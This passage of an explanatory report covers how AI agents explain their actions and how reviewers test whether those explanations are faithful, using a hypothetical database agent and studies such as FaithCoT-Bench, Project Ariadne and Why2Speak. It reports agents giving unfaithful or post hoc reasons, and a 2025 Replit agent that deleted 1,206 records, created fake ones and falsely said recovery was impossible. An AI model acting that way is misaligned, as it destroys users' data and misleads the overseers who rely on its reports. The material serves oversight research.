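- Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

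This gives six factors. The user can also ask a contrastive question, which has the form "why did you do this instead of that?" If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two factors remain:

| Factor | Kind | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I have my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No |
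| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No |
| I prefer using my own card to using a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen can't explain the choice of card. When the user doesn't name an alternative, the program finds every action that could have replaced the real one and keeps any factor that helps explain why the real action was chosen over at least one of them.

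Winikoff used 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, to test how much this shortens explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length no matter how long the full one became. The method is therefore attractive for long tasks, where a full explanation could list conditions from dozens of earlier steps.

### How a shorter answer can hide the change

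The program also leaves out conditions that the user can supposedly take for granted. One filter removes a precondition if an earlier step necessarily supplied it. An agent that buys coffee at the shop doesn't mention being at the shop, because it has just gone there. For an action $A$, the preconditions that stay in the explanation are

$$\text{pre}(A) \setminus \{c : c \in \text{post}(N) \text{ for some earlier action } N \text{ that had to come before } A\},$$

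where $\text{pre}$ and $\text{post}$ stand for an action's preconditions and effects. Nothing in the formula tests whether $c$ remained true between $N$ and $A$.

When someone asks a contrastive question ("why X and not F?"), the program applies a further filter that removes the preconditions of every action before X. Winikoff assumes, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, that X is the first action the person didn't expect, so the program treats everything before it as correct and irrelevant.

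Suppose the database agent has deleted record 17 in the belief that its duplicate, record 905, still exists. A developer has written a tree in which the agent can delete or keep each listed record, deletion requires the approval from step 2, and the removal of record 905 requires that record to be long inactive. For these two records, Winikoff's method would give:

| Fact | "Why did you delete record 17?" | "Why did you delete it instead of keeping it?" |
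|---|---|---|
| The agent wants each customer to have exactly one record | Included | Left out |
| The agent believes that record 17 has a duplicate | Included | Included |
| The agent prefers deleting a duplicate to keeping it | Included | Included |
| The user approved the deletion | Left out | Left out |
| Record 905 was long inactive | Included | Left out |
| Record 905 was the duplicate and is now gone | Absent | Absent |

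Both answers omit the approval because step 2 supplied it, so they would look the same if the user had withdrawn it at step 3. The full answer at least contains a clue that the agent did something to record 905, but the contrastive answer contains nothing about step 3, the step that made the deletion wrong.

The user asked the agent to remove inactive records, so they accept step 3, but they don't know that it affected step 4. A user can accept an action without knowing all its effects, so the problem here isn't with Grice's principle.

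A safer filter would leave out a condition only if nothing could have made it false since an earlier step supplied it. Planners apply the same test to causal links. A contrastive answer could also start from what the agent last told the user. The user last heard from the agent at step 2, so the answer should include any later change to a premise of the deletion, even if the user doesn't object to the step that caused the change.

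Including times in the explanation would also help. Winikoff's formal definition attaches a time to every factor, but the rest of his paper omits them. The time should be when the agent last checked the fact, because "At step 4, I believed that record 17 had a duplicate" makes old information look current. A more useful answer would be: "Record 17 had a duplicate, record 905, when I searched at step 1. I removed record 905 at step 3." A user who knows nothing else about the task can see from this that record 17 may no longer have a duplicate.

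To produce such an answer, the agent has to store what it observed separately from what it concluded. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a BDI agent that stores its raw sensor data with the corresponding beliefs and records which plan each event triggered. A separate component uses these records to explain past actions. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) presents a display that links an action to its sources of information and the goals it serves. A user can also ask what would be affected if part of the plan failed, for example if a rover broke down. Asking this about record 905 before step 3 would have shown that the deletion of record 17 depended on it. The display covers only the final plan, so it can't explain why the planner rejected other options.

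These explanations are easier to build for a BDI agent than for a language model, which has no built-in tree of goals and conditions. Winikoff suggests that other kinds of agent could be explained by inferring the beliefs and intentions that would account for their observed behaviour, but an inferred belief has no record of when the agent last checked it.

### Whether explanations helped people

Winikoff tested the explanations on people recruited online, and kept 104 of 161 responses after removing those that failed attention checks or were inconsistent. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

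They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly between the groups in any scenario.

The clearest difference was in trust. The table shows the median trust in each system on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
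|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. (Winikoff reverses the two medians in the last row when he compares full explanations with none, but they are still the lowest.) Participants with contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly in two scenarios, but felt they understood the system better in only one of six. This last finding is weak, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about 26% of the time even if the explanations made no difference.

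In two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. Yet in the same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both kinds together, so people may prefer an explanation that makes them more doubtful.

The wording of the contrastive answers suggests why readers preferred the full version. In one of the two scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive answer, "I did this because I have a spatula", explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake but omits that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive answer was that the drone wasn't at the station yet, with no mention of the battery. Each answer addressed an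 alternative that readers probably hadn't considered and left out the reason they wanted. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so people were right to trust them more. The study can't show whether people would notice a bad reason. If an agent is about to delete the only records of 60 customers, it would be better for its explanation to lower people's confidence than to raise it.

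### Asking a simulator what would have happened

Another way to explain an agent's choice is to change the situation and see whether the agent still makes it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that does this for self-driving cars. When a user asks about a car's action, a language model queries a driving simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently, or check what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. It reads each result and queries the simulator again, for up to ten rounds, before writing an explanation.

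In one scenario, a car changes lanes after a second car cuts in front of it and slows to turn. The first car stays in its lane when the model removes the second car, but has to slow down when the model leaves the second car there and prevents the lane change. The explanation can then give the second car as the cause of the lane change and avoiding the loss of speed as the reason for it.

Gyevnár and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that the same models wrote without the simulator, across ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged how well each explanation matched an expert's, then used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action:

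| Model (without AXIS → with AXIS) | Perceived correctness, 1 to 5 | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Perceived correctness rose for all five models, goal prediction improved for four, and prediction of the next action improved for only two. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals, so on average the explanations written without the simulator didn't help it predict goals.

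The comparison gives AXIS an advantage, because Gyevnár and colleagues used its best-scoring explanation from any round, while the simpler method had no rounds to choose from. No people took part, and Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge gave lower scores to explanations that omitted exact times and distances, which human readers may not want. AXIS also performed poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The models assumed that everyone drove sensibly, so they never queried the simulator about irrational driving.

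A copy of the customer database could serve as the simulator for step 4. Suppose the model uses it to test what would have happened if the agent hadn't removed record 905. The careless agent would have deleted record 17 anyway, so by AXIS's standard the removal wasn't a cause of the deletion. But the outcome would have been different, because the customer would still have had one record. Unless the model compares the outcomes as well as the agent's choices, its explanation will treat step 3 as irrelevant.

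Methods that trace an action to earlier parts of the trajectory also fail to show what the agent wrongly ignored. Qian and colleagues (2026) developed one such method in *The Why Behind the Action* and tested it on eight constructed trajectories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which methods must rank the parts of a trajectory that contributed to a behaviour. For the careless database agent, a perfect ranking would put the search result and the approval near the top and step 3 near the bottom, because the agent ignored step 3. The ranking would be faithful, but it wouldn't show the user what had made the deletion wrong.

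### Letting a language model tell the story

The simplest method is to give a language model the record of a run and ask it to explain what happened. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) compares this with a pipeline that first turns the record into a structured, step-by-step report, then writes the explanation from the report. Overall, 97% of the pipeline's explanations received positive ratings, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly. Among the direct explanations, 73% received positive ratings for completeness, but 46% received a "Disagree" on whether they were faithful to the record.

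A structured report helps only if it includes the information an explanation needs. When a language model wrote the report instead, 90% of the resulting explanations were rated as faithful to it, but only 48% were rated as complete. Similarly, the database agent could repeat its one-line summary accurately and still tell the user nothing about the 90 records. These ratings measure agreement with a written record, and separate tests are needed to check whether that record shows what caused the agent to act.

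### A model answer for step 4

Chaduvula and colleagues propose packaging an agent's explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of checks on its reliability, which they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. For the database agent, the evidence would be the two searches, the list of removals from step 3, the user's approval and the erasure requests. A check could confirm that every record number falls into exactly one group and that the groups add up to 1,200. The user doesn't need to read all this, but should be able to open it from the answer. Full explanations did badly in Winikoff's study, so the answer itself should start with what the agent is doing and mention only the reasons that differ between groups of records.

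Suppose the agent searches again before step 4, compares the result with its list, and finds the erasure requests. If the user asks why it is deleting these records, it could answer:

> "I'm deleting 1,140 of the 1,200 records on the list and keeping the other 60. I searched again just now, and 1,110 of them still have duplicates, which is why you approved the deletion at step 2. The other 90 had duplicates when you approved the list, but I permanently removed those duplicates at step 3 because they were long inactive. I should have compared the two lists first. I'm deleting 30 of the 90 because those customers have asked us to erase their data. Company policy lets me carry out such requests, and I'm relying on that policy, not on your approval. I haven't yet checked whether their data is also in our mailing lists or order histories. The remaining 60 are now our only records of those customers.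 You approved deleting them as duplicates, which they no longer are, and I have no other reason to delete them, so I'm keeping them."

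## How to check whether the explanation is true

The model answer for step 4 makes two kinds of claim. "1,110 of them still have duplicates" is about the database, and anyone with access can test it by running a search. "I'm relying on that policy, not on your approval" is about what led the agent to act, which a search can't confirm. A reviewer can check that the justification is correct by comparing each premise and permission with the logs and with the state when the agent acted. The reviewer can then test whether the explanation is faithful by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the action changes.

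### Comparing the justification with the logs

Suppose the agent has deleted record 23 and explained that the customer asked for erasure. A reviewer can test this justification without knowing how the model works:

| Claim | Where to look | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for erasure | The request, with its date | The customer withdrew it before the deletion |
| Company policy let the agent comply | The policy in force at the time | The company had suspended the policy |
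| The record no longer had a duplicate | The removals at step 3, and a search at the time of deletion | The customer had a third record that the agent missed |
| The agent deleted record 23 and nothing else | The database's own log | The log lists another deletion |

As in commit-time authorization, every part must hold at the moment of deletion, and all the parts must belong to the same justification. The evidence should come from the database and the company's other systems, because the agent's summary may be out of date.

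### Passing one check and failing the other

If an agent deletes record 23 as a duplicate but cites the erasure request, its justification is correct but its explanation is unfaithful, because the request isn't why it deleted the record. If it deletes record 17 because of the list from step 1 and says so, its explanation is faithful even though the list doesn't justify the deletion.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, found many cases of both kinds when models answered questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts read each reasoning trace and judged whether it was faithful:

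| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the right answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and about 48% of the wrong ones came with faithful reasoning, so a right answer is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is faithful. The four models are now old. The experts couldn't see inside them, so their labels are informed judgements based on visible signs, such as skipped steps or evidence chosen to fit the answer.

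### Altering the written reasoning

A tester can change either the agent's written reasoning or the fact it mentions, then see whether the action changes. If the agent writes "record 17 has a duplicate", the tester can change that sentence to check whether the action depends on the written reasoning, or change the search result behind it to check whether the action depends on the fact. An explanation can name the right fact even if the agent would have acted the same way without writing anything.

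Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, altered the reasoning. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question step by step. The test program reversed the logic of its first step, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the two answers were. For an original answer $a$, a new answer $a^*$ and a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*).$$

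A score near 0 means that the altered step made almost no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation when a strong alteration leaves the answer nearly the same:

| Questions | Average similarity of the two answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the program made the agent start from the claim that humans do not cause global warming. The agent still gave almost the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97.

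Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is often for show, but an answer can also stay the same because the agent notices the false step and corrects it, which he reports happened often. If the new reasoning explicitly rejects the false premise, it may accurately describe how the agent reached its answer, yet the test still counts a violation. The lower violation rate in mathematics fits this reading, since a model can recall a well-known fact without the step but often needs an intermediate result to finish a calculation. The small models in the reasoning-swap experiments had to track changing file locks, and they mostly acted on whichever text they received.

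The size of the study is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but later refers to 30 audited traces, with violations in 76.7%. The table must be based on more than 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 and one that rounds to 92% needs at least another 12, for a total of 35. The study tested only answers, so it doesn't show how often an agent would make the same tool call after such an alteration.

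Shen and colleagues tested several methods of this kind against their experts' labels. Adding mistakes to the reasoning worked fairly well in mathematics for two of the four models, but less reliably on factual questions, where the altered step often didn't matter to the answer. Language models that read the reasoning and judged it usually agreed best with the experts, but the comparison favours them because the experts had also judged the text by reading it.

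### Finding which part of a trajectory drove an action

Attribution methods start from the action and look for the parts of the trajectory that made it likely. *The Why Behind the Action* does this in two stages. It first shows the model the history one piece at a time and measures how probable the agent's actual action is after each piece. If $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the first $i$ pieces and $a$ is the action, the gain from piece $i$ is

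$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

If a search result raises the probability of a deletion from 10% to 40%, its gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The method then takes the pieces with the largest gains and scores each sentence in them. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and keeping only that sentence makes the action likely.

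In one of the eight test trajectories, an agent plans to leave a parcel at the front door, the user reports a heavy rainstorm, and the agent updates its memory and switches to the garage. The method gave the highest score to the step in which the agent retrieved and updated its memory, especially the entries for heavy rain and high risk. This supports "because of the rain" as an explanation. It also shows that the method may give a high score to the agent's note about a change, even though the user reported the change.

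Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only removes sentences. These figures measure agreement with human opinion about the cause, because the researchers had no independent way to establish what the cause was.

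For the database agent, a low score would cast some doubt on a stated reason. If the agent claims to have deleted record 23 because of the erasure request, but the request barely raised the probability of deletion, something else may have led to the deletion. But the score would also be low if the approved list had already made the deletion almost certain, since the request could then add little. Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this problem with a related measure in *Why2Speak*. Their model gave its decision a probability close to 1 whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so changes in probability couldn't show what the reasoning had contributed.

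### When a stated reason matches the right one

Mendi and Bent studied an assistant, a version of Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. When it speaks, it should have a reason, such as a factual error to correct or a term to define. The dataset labels each conversation with the right reason, which is one of five types. GPT-5 read what the assistant had written before deciding and sorted its stated reason into the same five types.

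The stated reason matched the label in 38% of cases before training, 42.5% after the researchers rewarded correct decisions, and 47% after they also rewarded decisions that depended on the model's reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that this rise isn't evidence of greater faithfulness. The comparison measures whether the model named the right reason, which it could do without acting on that reason.

The percentages are also unreliable. Two people who independently sorted 120 of the stated reasons chose the same type for only 46, so a difference of nine points may partly reflect how GPT-5 distinguished the types.

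A separate test measured how much the decision depended on the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The filler disrupted the usual format, which pushed the model towards speaking almost every time. Because disrupting the format can change decisions by itself, the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two results is a better estimate of how much the reasoning's content mattered than the 27.7% figure.

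With the extra reward, the model named the labelled reason more often but didn't depend more on what it wrote. The difference ranged from 6.3 to 11.0 points across three separate training runs, all below the original 12.6.

### Why the timing of a probe matters

Researchers can also look for a reason inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute its next word. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as the decision the agent will make.

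Mendi and Bent used a probe to predict the model's decision before and after its reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.66, about the same as the 0.63 that a simple program got from the words of the conversation alone. The probe's score was still near that level three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 at the end. In a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored almost 1 before the model had written anything. The difference suggests that the reasoning model did not decide first and then invent an argument. The early score was somewhat higher on full conversations than on the short extracts used for these figures, so the result may not hold everywhere.

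A probe for the stated reason provides much weaker evidence if it is run after the model has written its reasoning. Once the model has written that the group has the wrong deadline, its activations contain information about that sentence, so a probe that detects "factual correction" may only be recovering what the model just wrote. Before the reasoning there is no such text, so a match must come from the conversation or from something the model has already worked out.

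To tell these apart, the researchers looked at cases where the stated reason differed from the label. There were 89 for the original model:

| When they probed | Probe matched the label | Probe matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 35% | 26% |
| After the reasoning | 20% | 40% |

The probe matched the stated reason more often than the label only after the model had written its reason. Mendi and Bent report that the early match largely disappeared in every version, but their figures for one trained version don't fit this. In that version, the probe matched the stated reason in 51% of cases at both times, although neither result was statistically significant.

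A match before the reasoning would be better evidence that the reason was already present, but it wouldn't prove that the model used that reason. An explanation without an early match can still be faithful, because the model may work out its reason as it writes.

### Replaying the history with and without the change

None of these studies tests what happens to both an agent's action and its explanation when one of its own earlier steps makes a premise false. The joint replay test below is a new construction for that purpose. It isn't a published method and has no results yet. For record 17, it would work as follows:

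1. The tester copies the agent's history and the database as they stood just before step 4. In this version, step 3 has removed record 905, the duplicate of record 17.
2. The tester makes a second version in which step 3 removed record 912 instead, an inactive record with no connection to the list. Record 17 still has its duplicate, and everything else stays the same.
3. The agent continues from each version many times, using a working copy of the database.
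4. In every run, the tester records whether the agent deleted record 17 and which facts it gave as its reason.

The tester replaces one record number with another instead of cutting out step 3, because the agent might act differently if its history looked incomplete. Mendi and Bent used filler for the same reason.

The test has four possible results, and the right one depends on the record:

| Action changes? | Explanation changes? | Meaning in the database example |
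|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right for record 17, if the agent keeps it when the duplicate is gone and gives that as the reason |
| Yes | No | The agent responds to the lost duplicate, but its explanation leaves out what made the difference |
| No | Yes | Right for record 23, if the agent switches from the duplicate to the erasure request. For record 17, the agent mentions the loss but deletes the only copy anyway |
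| No | No | Right for a record whose duplicate was safe in both versions. For record 17, the agent has missed the change |

The careless agent, which deletes all 1,200 records and always gives the same reason, would get the last result every time. That is right for 1,110 records and wrong for the other 90.

Some results need another replay. If the agent deletes record 23 in both versions but cites the erasure request only when the duplicate is gone, the tester should remove the request as well as the duplicate. If the agent still deletes the record, it was acting on something else. If the agent misses the change to record 17 and explains the deletion by saying that record 23 has a duplicate, it may be accurately reporting an outdated belief. The tester can check this by removing the pair from the search result at step 1.

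An explanation can also stay the same because it is too general. "I delete listed records only if they have a duplicate" may be true in both versions, even if the agent deletes record 17 in one and keeps it in the other. So the tester should ask what the agent found about record 17.

Models vary from run to run, so each version needs to be replayed several times, and the action and explanation need to be compared within each run. Suppose that after losing the duplicate, the agent keeps record 17 in 14 of 20 runs and mentions the loss in 14. It could have done both in the same 14 runs, or in as few as 8.

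*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It tested driving models that write their reasoning and then plan a path. An image generator added hazards, such as a falling cyclist or an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane, to 66 scenes. A language model then judged whether the reasoning and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether the reasoning correctly accounted for the path.

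The model trained for consistent reasoning changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%, but met the joint standard in only 7.6%. For Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model, the figures were 15.4%, 16.9% and 4.6%. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but planned to steer without slowing down. The two models differed by only about two scenes on the joint standard, which is weak evidence that the training helped. The more important finding is that every model scored higher when reasoning and action were scored separately than when they were scored together. All the hazards called for a change of action, so the experiment had no case like record 23, where only the reason should change.

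### What a replay can't show

Even when both the action and the explanation change, the test doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the action inside the model. Suppose the database displays a general warning whenever the only copy of some data is at risk. The agent might stop because of the warning and then mention the lost duplicate because it had also read about that. The tester would have to vary the warning separately. A replay also tests only the changes someone thought to make.

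The agent can respond to a change only if it can find out about it. If an employee deletes the duplicate through other software, the text in the agent's context may be the same as if the duplicate were still there. If the agent's action is also the same, we learn that it didn't search again, but we learn little about whether its explanation is faithful.

A replay from a fixed history can also differ from a live run. The agent in the second version continues from reasoning that the original run produced, including any mention of record 905 that the tester forgot to edit. It might have searched earlier or taken the steps in a different order if it had acted from the start. If the tester uses saved tool results instead of a working database, the agent can't get answers to new questions, so it may look careless only because it had no way to check.

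Later steps can differ too. Foutter and colleagues scored planned paths without letting the vehicle drive them, and noted that such tests miss accumulated errors and the vehicle's later reactions. A live database agent might delete record 17, discover at step 50 that a customer is missing, and restore the record from a backup. A replay that ends at step 4 would miss the recovery, while a longer one would have to simulate everything the agent might encounter.

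Starting from the same random seed doesn't guarantee an identical run. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, ran several requests at once and drew random numbers from a shared sequence, so a reply that arrived slightly earlier could take a number meant for another. For closely matched comparisons, they fixed the order of events and handled requests one at a time.

### Accounts written after the act

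Magistrali and Shani's experiment also shows how easily a model can justify an action that its reasoning didn't produce. Groups of agents, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The software read the probability of each choice from the model's output and picked the action at random using those probabilities. The model's written reason could therefore argue for one choice when the software had picked the other.

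In groups where agents could read one another's reasons, the software discarded any reason that contradicted the agent's action and prompted the model for a new one that fitted. The original reason contradicted the action in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The model supplied a new reason in 11.0% of all decisions, and the other 16.2% were left with none. The new reasons couldn't have caused the actions, because the software had already chosen the actions. Magistrali and Shani call these reasons post hoc justifications.

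The experiment's design produced these rates, so they don't show how often ordinary agents do this. But if the database agent's log contained only the final explanation, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had that reason before the deletion or came up with it afterward to fit. The software should save what the agent wrote before acting and timestamp any later explanation.

An agent that explains an action afterwards can also be wrong about the current state. In the 2025 Replit case, the coding agent that deleted 1,206 executive records also created 4,000 fake user records, according to Huang, who draws on a report in *Fortune*. When the user asked whether the deleted data could be recovered, the agent falsely said it couldn't.

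Huang describes the agent's false answer as deception, but the answer alone doesn't establish that, because an agent that had never tried to restore the data might have assumed it was gone. The user could have checked the answer by attempting a recovery, without settling the agent's motive. A reviewer also needs specific evidence, because a check that only counted the rows in the database could have missed the loss of 1,206 records after the agent had added 4,000 fake ones.

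### How far to rely on the reasoning of frontier models

Many earlier tests of faithfulness relied on misleading hints. A researcher would add a line such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and see whether the model switched to B without mentioning the professor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say this test no longer works well because the most capable models now mostly ignore such hints. Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said in that model's safety report that it had no good dedicated test of faithful reasoning to replace it. When a model ignores a hint, its answer doesn't change, so it has no influence to disclose, and passing the test shows little about whether its other explanations are faithful.

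Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They used 7,000 pairs of related questions about health, business and ethics. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. If $p_0$ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $p_1$ the share with it, the gain is

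$$G = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

If explanations raise correct predictions from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, and the largest gain was about that size. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides that an outsider could not guess from the answer.

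A model's explanation can mislead in a particular case. GPT-5.2 explained one moral decision by saying that it would not actively cause harm. When researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose the option that actively caused harm. It did not mention gender in either explanation.

These tests used single questions rather than long tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. They also didn't measure whether a model can explain an action after its own earlier steps have changed the situation. For now, reasoning traces from such models are useful evidence of how they tend to decide, but a trace alone can't establish why an agent took a particular action.

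### Whether a justification has to be the cause

One might object that what led the agent to act doesn't matter. If the customer with record 23 asked for erasure and company policy lets the agent comply, deleting the record is right. The user has a good reason for the deletion, and whether the agent acted on that reason seems to be a separate question about psychology.

The objection is correct if the user is only deciding whether to approve that single deletion. The user needs to know that the request is real, the policy is in force and the agent will delete the right record. A correct justification covers all of this, even if the agent was only following its old list.

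The cause of an action matters for predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose two agents delete record 23 and both cite the request as their reason, but the second actually deleted it because it was on the list from step 1. The user has equally good grounds to approve either deletion. Record 17 is also on the list, but nobody has asked to erase it, and it is a customer's only record. The first agent keeps it and the second deletes it. A user who believed the second agent's explanation would have expected it to keep record 17.

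Approvals often depend on predicting what the agent will do. A user who checks ten deletions and then lets the agent handle the other 1,190 is predicting that it will treat them the same way. Correct justifications for the first ten support that prediction only if the agent would have acted differently without those reasons.

An explanation can help users predict what an agent will do if it accurately describes what the decision depended on, even if the written reasoning didn't cause the action. It can still help if more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Mayne and colleagues expect. An explanation of a mistake can help too. "I'm deleting record 17 because step 1 listed it" is not a good reason to approve the deletion, but the user can predict from it which other records the agent is about to delete.
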